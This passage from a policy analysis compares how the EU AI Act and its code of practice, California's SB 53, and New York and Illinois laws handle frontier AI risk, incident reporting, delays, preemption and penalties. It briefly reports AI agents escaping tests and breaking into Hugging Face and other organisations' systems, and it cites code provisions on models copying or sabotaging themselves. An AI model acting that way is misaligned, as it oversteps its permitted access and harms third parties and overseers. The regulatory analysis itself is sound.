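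New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident as California does, so their laws would probably not have required a report either. New York's new office could widen the reporting duty by regulation. California would need new legislation to do the same, and OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

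## The EU's duties for general-purpose models and the voluntary code

OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the European AI Office, and commentators disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required this report but may not require reports of future incidents. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that OpenAI may not have had to report the intrusion.

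Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act impose binding duties on every provider they cover. Providers can meet those duties by following the voluntary code of practice or in other ways.

### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 sets the basic duties on documentation, copyright and training data for all general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Its current text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, also requires providers to explain a model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it. Providers of free open-source models don't have to prepare documentation for regulators or those companies unless the model poses systemic risk.

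A systemic risk is specific to the most advanced models and could have a significant impact on the EU market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model above the 10^25 threshold is only presumed to pose such a risk, and its provider can try to rebut that presumption. These guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

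The presumption may soon cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties, and they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to update the threshold or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. Otherwise, duties written with OpenAI and Google in mind will also apply to companies well behind the frontier.

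For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties, which the advocacy group Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website:

1. Evaluation: test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which people try to make it misbehave.
2. Risk mitigation: assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use.
3. Incident reporting: track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay".
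4. Cybersecurity: protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately.

Article 55 doesn't specify how much risk is too much. But a provider that ignored a serious risk would violate it, whereas under SB 53 the same provider would face a penalty only if ignoring the risk violated its own framework.

### How the code works, step by step

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and contains ten commitments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives in full.

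A signatory first writes a safety framework and sends the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if, for example, a near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. The review must record any failure to follow the framework. The signatory may rewrite the framework, but the new version must be at least "state of the art", which the code defines as going beyond the best practice that providers accept. A company would therefore find it harder than in California to weaken its framework on the grounds that competitors do less.

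The signatory then identifies the risks of each model. It must always consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

A developer that signs the code must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it develops scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. Testers must draw out at least as much of the model's capability as a realistic attacker could, and the code suggests giving them at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

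Next, the signatory decides how much risk it will accept. For each of the four listed risks, it defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For cyberattacks, a lower tier might be the ability to break into poorly defended systems, and a higher one the ability to break into well-defended systems without human help. The signatory explains which tiers are acceptable with which safeguards, and adds a safety margin in case its tests understate the model's abilities. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if the risk is acceptable by these criteria.

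SB 53 contains no such rule. However, the code lets the company set the criteria, so a company can make a risk "acceptable" by defining the term generously. The company must justify its definition to the AI Office, which at least gives the regulator something to challenge.

Signatories also choose their own safeguards, though these must withstand attempts to get around them. The code is more prescriptive about security. Companies must plan for attackers comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They must also plan for insiders, including AI models trying to copy or sabotage themselves. An appendix lists specific measures, such as encrypting weights and running models in isolated environments, and a company that departs from one must achieve the same objective another way. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable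 than one anyone can already download.

Before launch, a signatory writes a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. The report includes all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The signatory gives the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. A signatory acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 working days late if it provides an interim report. It must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The signatory doesn't need the AI Office's approval of the report before launch.

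The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. SB 53's publication duties are stricter.

Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, but the code allows two exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluation if the new model is no more dangerous than an earlier one that qualifies as safe, which will rarely be true of a frontier model. It can also proceed if it searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and finds no qualified evaluators. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception is easier to abuse, since the company runs the search and decides who is qualified.

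After launch, the company must give suitable outside researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not sue them over their findings if they follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay their publication by more than 30 working days.

The code also covers who is responsible for risk inside the company. A company can comply, for example, by having a board committee oversee risk and assigning the monitoring to an executive who doesn't run research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) treats this as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification, and adds a checklist.

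Reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then update the AI Office every four weeks and send a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* the law firm act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice.

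| Step | EU code | SB 53 | Who decides the content under the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Four listed risks, plus any others found | Catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it | The code sets a minimum |
| Define acceptable risk | Measurable tiers and a safety margin | Describe any thresholds | The provider |
| Decide whether to proceed | Only if risk is acceptable | Describe how the company reviews its assessments | The provider, using its own criteria |
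| Outside evaluation | Required, with two exceptions | Describe any use of third parties | The code, but the provider picks the evaluators |
| Security | Minimum attacker and a list of measures | Describe protection of unreleased weights | The code sets a minimum |
| Report to the regulator | Unredacted framework and Model Report | Summaries of risks from internal use | The code sets the topics |
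| Publication | Summaries, where necessary | Framework and a report on each new model | Mostly the provider |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | The code |

### From the third draft to the final text

The code became shorter during drafting. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, had 16 safety commitments, while the final July text had ten. The drafters also dropped a set of performance indicators.

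The drafters merged some commitments, so the code changed less than the number of commitments suggests. Outside evaluation, for instance, moved from its own commitment to an appendix, but signatories still have to arrange it. But the final text mentions protection for employees who report risks only as an example of a "healthy risk culture", so a signatory could adopt other examples instead. EU whistleblower law still protects the employees it covers, though the chairs warned that this protection had gaps.

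Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that companies were attacking the EU's digital rules as too burdensome at the time, and that the code appeared about two months late. Industry pressure is therefore a plausible reason for the cuts, but this evidence doesn't show which company obtained which change. The chairs say they also took feedback from civil society and had to work within "challenging legal constraints". One such constraint is that a code meant to show compliance with the Act cannot easily demand more than the Act does.

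### Who signed and what refusal costs

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. The shorter list makes little difference at the frontier, since it included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It did not include DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI, three of the leading Chinese developers.

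xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of the code, and *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it still had not signed in late July 2026.

Companies can legally refuse to sign the code. Meta, which refused, has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as OpenAI and faces the same maximum fine, but it has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance. According to Lawfare, the Commission has told companies outside the code to expect more requests for information and to supply more detail. Refusing therefore mostly leads to extra legal work and closer attention from the regulator.

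Signing the code doesn't guarantee compliance either. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Only a harmonised European standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request, gives a company a legal presumption of compliance. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) still describes the code as the default way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission will probably compare Meta's alternatives with the code too, so parts of the code could influence how the Act applies to a company that rejected the code.

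### An internal test that goes wrong

Suppose a developer is testing a model that nobody in the EU can buy yet, and the model escapes and attacks another company. Article 55 requires the developer to report this only if the Act covers the model and the event counts as a "serious incident", and both points are unsettled.

The Act arguably does not cover general-purpose models before they are placed on the market. It applies to providers that place such models on the EU market. Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a model is placed on the market or put into service. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, interprets these provisions as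 putting such pre-market models outside the Act.

But Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says that, in the Commission's view, duties begin when the main training run starts. Recital 97 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The recital exempts some purely internal uses, but the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says this exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. However, the recital also repeats the exclusion for research before a model goes on the market, which confuses matters.

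These passages would be consistent if a model's eventual release brought its earlier development under the Act. But the Act would then never cover a model that the company keeps to itself, and a duty to report within days would depend on a release decision that the company might not make for months.

Pistillo (2025) argues for a broader reading in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*: recital 97 treats a model as being on the market when a company builds it into a system and puts that system into service for its own use in the EU. A separate exemption, for models that serve only scientific research, would rarely help a company that uses AI to develop products. Pistillo compares this exemption with EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and treats product development differently. By analogy, running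 agents at scale to build a company's next model is closer to industrial production than to a laboratory experiment.

This argument works better for a model that staff use every day than for one still in testing. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, acknowledges in its summary that the exemption in Article 2(8) covers the period before any deployment, including internal deployment. OpenAI could therefore argue that a model it had only evaluated was outside the Act. It could also point out that "own use in the Union" may not include tests run from California. SB 53 avoids much of this debate because it explicitly mentions internal use.

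The Hugging Face case is easier because some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. If OpenAI was offering that model in the EU, Article 55 applied to it, and the AI Office didn't need to settle the status of the experimental model that the other agents ran on. If OpenAI had tested only the experimental model, the same attack might have fallen outside the Act.

Even for a covered model, only serious incidents must be reported. The Act's definition, also available from Mishcon de Reya, lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds cyberattacks, which the Act's definition doesn't mention, and would have required a signatory to report the intrusion within five days of discovering its model's role. OpenAI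 discovered its model's role on 20 July, so its deadline would have been 25 July. But under the code, the Act's definitions prevail in a conflict, so a company could argue that a break-in causing none of the listed harms was not a serious incident. The AI Office could answer that stealing code is serious harm to property, or that the agents infringed a fundamental right if they took Europeans' personal data.

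The Commission's other guidance hasn't resolved this question. Its draft guidelines on serious incidents (European Commission, 2025) interpret Article 73, a separate duty for high-risk AI systems. In September 2026, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* noted that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported. By October the EU was looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described whether the Act covers models that escape from tests as an open question.

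The code partly makes up for the lack of a duty to report near misses. If OpenAI's agents had reached the internet in May without harming anyone, OpenAI would not have had to file an incident report. But if the event cast doubt on its case that a model on the market was safe, it would have had to update that model's report and send the new version to the AI Office, while the state of California would have received nothing.

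### The strictest instrument or a record of existing practice

On paper, the chairs' chapter is the most demanding instrument now in force for frontier developers. California has no equivalent of the rule on proceeding, the outside evaluations or the unredacted Model Report. The chairs' description of the chapter as "the best framework of its kind in the world" counts for little because they wrote it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers, and thought it might influence norms elsewhere as a minimum standard.

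Critics can reply that much of the code was already in companies' policies. METR (2025) published a template for a safety framework based mainly on the code and secondarily on common elements of existing company policies, and the two fit together easily. The Seoul commitments had already included risk thresholds and a promise to hold back dangerous models. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI set out in July 2026 how its safety work lines up with the code. A company could publish such an account whether or not it had changed its practices.

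Each description is accurate for a different part of the code. Companies have less room to set themselves easier obligations under the rules on what to send the AI Office, when to report an incident and when to bring in outsiders. They have much more room under the rule on whether to release a model, because each company defines acceptable risk for itself. That rule is also the closest to what developers had already promised.

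Even there, the code may have had some effect. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promised not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, a promise that the code required and SB 53 did not. If OpenAI made it to satisfy the code, California's Attorney General can enforce a commitment that came from a voluntary European document.

The weak point is still the reliance on the company's own judgement. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes a November open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warned that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. When OpenAI found that Astra had reached its critical threshold for cyberattacks, for example, the code did not rule out a release. OpenAI had to conclude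 that the remaining risk was acceptable and explain why to the AI Office, which would need considerable expertise of its own to show that the explanation was wrong.

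## Delayed start dates and federal preemption

In July 2026, six days before the EU's rules for many high-risk AI systems were due to take effect, a new regulation called the AI Omnibus postponed them by 16 months. Most of the postponed rules do not apply to frontier developers, though critics cite the regulation as proof that Europe is retreating from its AI Act. In the United States, the bigger threat to the state laws is that the Trump administration and some members of Congress want to override them.

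### What the AI Omnibus postponed

The AI Act classifies an application as high-risk if its mistakes could seriously harm people. Some high-risk systems are stand-alone, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. Others are safety components of regulated products such as toys and medical devices. Companies that make these systems must manage the risks and show that the systems meet the Act's requirements. Organisations that use them have lighter duties.

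The original start dates were 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2027 for embedded ones, according to the law firm Cooley. The Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

The delay will last much longer for some products. A company that starts selling a recruitment program in November 2027 can keep selling it for years without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

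None of this changes much for a company that trains frontier models. Its main duties under the Act apply to the model itself, regardless of how customers use it, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the Omnibus did not defer them. The delay for high-risk systems helps a frontier developer mainly if it sells its own product for a use such as recruitment.

Frontier developers got one short grace period. Providers must mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable way, and those whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The Commission and the Council had wanted to give them until February 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Omnibus also added a ban to the Act on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable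 people without their consent. The ban can apply to a general image generator if its provider could foresee such output and has no adequate safeguards against it.

| Duty | Original date | Current date | Mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Model developers |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Model developers |
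| Same duties for models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged | Model developers |
| EU marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Generative AI providers, including frontier developers |
| EU ban on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | Providers and users of image and video generators |
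| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Makers and users of applications |
| EU duties for high-risk systems in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Manufacturers |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Unchanged | Frontier developers |
| California's first public summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | Unchanged | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act | 19 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers |
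| Illinois framework and audit | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | Frontier developers |

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

Recital 40 of the Omnibus attributes the delay to late guidance and technical standards, which turn the Act's general requirements into specific procedures, and to member states that were slow to set up their national authorities.

These problems were real, and the European Commission had described them when it proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. Its draft would have started the duties six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. That design is sensible if the purpose is to wait for standards. But the Council and the Parliament replaced it with fixed dates, the latest that the draft would have allowed, so companies get the full delay even if the standards arrive early.

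The EU has also kept to its timetable when supporting documents were late. The code of practice for general-purpose models appeared only three weeks before the duties it covers began. Keeping the date carried little risk, since the Commission had no power to fine anyone for another year. Still, the comparison suggests late documents alone don't force a postponement.

Critics attribute the delay to lobbying, and companies had asked for one. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Cooley reports that member states also raised serious concerns about the pace. Companies got most of the pause they wanted for high-risk systems, but none for general-purpose models. Machinery makers got more than a pause, because most of the Act's high-risk provisions no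 longer apply directly to their products.

The evidence that American pressure caused the delay is weaker. Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation in Paris in February 2025, and that August President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. These statements show general pressure on European technology rules, but don't connect it to the high-risk dates. If American pressure had caused the delay, the EU would more likely have postponed the duties for general-purpose models, which fall largely on American firms. It kept those dates and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), gave the AI Office more power over products that companies build on their own general-purpose models. European banks, employers and manufacturers also benefit from the delay, so late standards and European lobbying explain it better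 than American pressure.

### Delays that affect frontier developers

The most important delay for frontier developers was in the AI Act from the start. Their duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them.

During that year, OpenAI released at least four flagship models. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began. GPT-5.1 followed in November and GPT-5.2 in December, and GPT-5.6 Sol was public by the following July. This count excludes specialised models and any versions between 5.2 and 5.6. A one-year transition would be short for a medical device maker, but it covered several generations of OpenAI's products.

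The duties applied to these launches, and the Commission can now investigate any of the models that are still on the market. But a risk assessment is most useful before a launch, and before these launches the Commission could not fine OpenAI for a poor assessment or order the company to improve it. The Hugging Face intrusion also happened about three weeks before the Commission's powers took effect.

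Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Companies will probably have replaced most of those models by then, since they will be at least two years old. But the exemption could also cover newer models, because the Commission's guidelines treat later development by the same provider as part of the same model if it builds on the same large pre-training run, the long first stage of training. A company could therefore argue that a version it released in 2026 is legally an old model. The AI Office would have good reason to resist this argument, because accepting it could exempt some of the most capable models on the market.

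In New York, amendments delayed the RAISE Act by more than nine months, long enough for about three flagship releases at OpenAI's pace. California's main duties took effect three months after Newsom signed SB 53, but the public has to wait longer for information about incidents. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form. The first summary may contain little, since the office didn't consider even the Hugging Face intrusion reportable.

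### Federal attempts to override state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute preempts, or overrides, any state law that conflicts with it. A federal agency's regulation can do the same if Congress has given the agency the necessary authority. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order.

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, therefore relies on lawsuits and funding restrictions. It directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds. California had particular reason for concern because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according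 to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

The Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. But creating it had no effect on any state law. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department must first refer a law to the task force, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must agree to block the law. Each step takes time, and courts set a high standard for preliminary injunctions.

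In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission also sought comments on a proposed policy statement, under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. By late November, neither this theory nor the task force had led to a court ruling against a state AI law.

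Congress could override state laws with a statute, but it hasn't passed one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. By November, Republicans were promoting new preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). A June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, combined federal requirements for frontier developers with a three-year limit on state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

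In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. If "new" has its ordinary meaning, California could keep SB 53 but couldn't broaden the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which excluded the Hugging Face intrusion.

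In return, the federal government would get a power that none of the three states has. It could issue orders restricting a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Senate negotiators have discussed going further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. They had not published a text by mid-September, so it was too early to judge whether the bill would protect the public better than the laws it would replace.

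The politics of preemption will change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House. Trahan now proposes "floor preemption", under which states could keep rules more protective than the federal ones. This would remove most of the danger to stricter state laws, though someone would have to decide which rules count as more protective.

### Whether the threat has weakened state law

Colorado offers the best evidence that federal pressure has delayed state AI laws. The state's 2024 AI Act regulated high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and was the only state AI law that Trump's order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In April 2026 xAI sued to block the act, and the Justice Department joined the case. A magistrate judge then protected companies from penalties until the court ruled on xAI's planned request for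 an injunction. The judge had not found the law unlawful, and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) notes that Colorado's own attorney general had joined the request to suspend deadlines in the case.

On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new law as focused on transparency and consumer rights and due to take effect in January 2027. EPIC objected that the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements.

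Federal pressure was probably one cause among several. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) attributes the effort to replace the law partly to the Trump administration. But Polis's working group had proposed a narrower law in March, before the lawsuit, and legislators had already tried to reform the act in two regular sessions and a special one. The federal threat was most effective in a state whose governor already wanted a weaker law. Polis had supported a moratorium on state AI laws, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

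There was no similar retreat on the frontier AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order. The amendments weakened it, but they followed SB 53, which California had enacted before the order, so federal pressure isn't needed to explain them. Illinois adopted the strictest of the three state laws in July 2026. That autumn, California enacted two further laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a state-recognised system for auditing AI, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The threat may have discouraged other legislators from introducing bills, but that effect would be very hard to measure.

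So far, the federal campaign has made the future of the frontier laws uncertain without visibly weakening them. That uncertainty can still affect what a developer does, especially if a duty won't apply for some time. The Illinois audit requirement doesn't start until 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would restrict states on audits, among other subjects. A developer might reasonably put off expensive preparations until it knows what Congress will do. It has much less reason to delay complying with SB 53, which already carries penalties.

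## Penalties, inspectors and the chance of being caught

Whether a penalty changes a developer's behaviour depends on how large it is and how likely the developer is to pay it. California's maximum penalty is too small to deter a large developer tempted to release a model early, no matter how well the state detects breaches. The EU's maximum is large enough, provided the Commission can find breaches and is willing to punish them.

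### The deterrence condition

A company that weighs a breach purely by its costs and benefits will refrain if

*p* × *F* + *L* > *G*

where *p* is the probability of a penalty, *F* is its size, *L* is the other losses the company expects, such as lost customers, and *G* is what it gains from the breach.

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue has promised in its safety framework to finish certain tests before every release. The tests on its new model need another week, and releasing the model without waiting would be worth $200 million. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of the company's revenue. Even if the Attorney General were certain to discover the breach and win the maximum penalty, the company would still be $199 million ahead, not counting any other losses.

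The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. For this company the limit is $1.5 billion, so the threat of a full fine is enough to deter it if the probability of that fine exceeds 200/1,500, or about 13 percent. Fast-growing companies are harder to deter because the limit depends on the previous year's turnover. If this company had doubled its revenue from $25 billion in the past year, the probability would have to exceed about 27 percent.

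| Law | Maximum for one violation | Equivalent in the company's revenue | Probability of a full penalty needed to outweigh $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 10 minutes | Impossible |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 32 minutes | Impossible |
| Illinois law | $3 million | 32 minutes | Impossible |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), first violation, $1 billion of training compute | $100 million | 18 hours | Impossible |
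| SB 1047 (vetoed), later violations, same compute | $300 million | 2 days | 67% |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 11 days | 13% |

The 13 percent figure is optimistic, because regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. The €890 million fine that the European Commission announced against Google in 2026 under another law, the Digital Markets Act, is less than 0.3 percent of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet. A fine of 0.3 percent of turnover would cost the developer in the example $150 million, and the developer would profit from the breach even if the fine were certain.

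Many companies obey the law as a matter of course, and on their lawyers' advice, without making this calculation for every duty. But the condition shows how much the penalty adds when a company would rather not comply, which depends on the duty. A developer that fails to send the state a quarterly risk summary saves perhaps a few days of staff time, so even a small chance of a $1 million penalty should be enough to make it file. SB 53's penalties are large enough to make a reluctant company file its paperwork, but too small to make it keep its most expensive promises.

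Business groups made nearly the opposite complaint. In the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis of the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups call a $1 million penalty excessive for a possible paperwork error and ask for at least 60 days to correct violations. They have a point about companies just above the $500 million revenue threshold, for which $1 million is more than 17 hours of revenue. Below that threshold, however, SB 53 is too lenient. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty section applies only to large ones.

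### Counting violations

SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a court could in principle apply the $1 million penalty more than once. The text on AGORA lists four kinds of breach: failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement about risk or compliance, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the framework. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* gives similar examples.

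The developer that skipped a week of testing has broken its framework and may also have published a misleading transparency report. Together, those two violations would carry a penalty of up to $2 million. If the framework promised 20 separate tests and the company skipped them all, the Attorney General could ask for about $20 million. A $200 million penalty would probably require the court to count each day the model stayed on sale as a new violation and award the maximum for 200 days.

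The statute doesn't rule this out, but it offers little support for it. New York's law sets an explicit daily penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement, and California's has no equivalent. Californian courts have sometimes counted large numbers of separate violations under consumer protection law. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 communications. It is easier to count many violations for misleading statements than for skipped tests.

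### Court orders and reputation

An order to stop selling a model would deter the company far more than the penalty would. The company estimates that a week's delay costs $200 million, so a four-week order would cost $800 million, and a 25 percent chance of such an order would cancel the gain. SB 53 gives the Attorney General no express power to seek one, but it preserves remedies under other laws, which is one reason complaints and lawsuits against OpenAI also rely on those laws.

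Reputation could also matter more than the fine. If the $1 million penalty were certain, another $199 million in losses, or 0.4 percent of annual revenue, would make the breach unprofitable. The company would lose about that much if one customer in 250 left for a year. Steptoe also mentions lost goodwill as a risk for companies that break the law.

But customers can react only to a breach they hear about, and they need a better company to switch to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests, so a customer who left one of them over its containment failures had few obvious alternatives. A successful lawsuit by the Attorney General would at least establish authoritatively that one company had broken its commitments, and the publicity might cost it more than the penalty.

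### Who can look inside a developer in California

Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties. The Attorney General can use general powers under state law to demand documents in an investigation, but first needs a reason to open one. No state body routinely inspects a developer's test records, interviews its engineers or runs its models. In the example, the state would see a transparency report and perhaps a summary of internal risks, both written by the developer.

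The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, but *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, finds that the office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a catastrophic risk unless a company has also broken the law. LawAI says both agencies need access to specialised expertise.

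The legislature did not plan for much enforcement. Its analysts estimated ongoing costs in the low millions of dollars a year for the Office of Emergency Services. They estimated that the Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, would need at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars if it hired enforcement staff, roughly the cost of one or two lawyers. They also warned that total costs could be significant if the Attorney General pursued cases. A contested case about whether a frontier developer tested a model properly would need expert witnesses and could easily cost the state more than one maximum penalty brings in.

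Even the list of covered companies is uncertain. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one, because outsiders often don't know how much compute a company has used. The count left out Anthropic, which had already published a framework to comply with the law. A company that didn't disclose its training compute would be harder to identify, and the state has no standing power to check.

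### Employees as a means of detection

Without inspectors, the people most likely to notice that a developer skipped its tests are those who were supposed to run them. SB 53 builds on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the authorities or to a suitable person inside the company. Breaking a safety framework is now illegal, so this protection covers employees in any job who report skipped tests.

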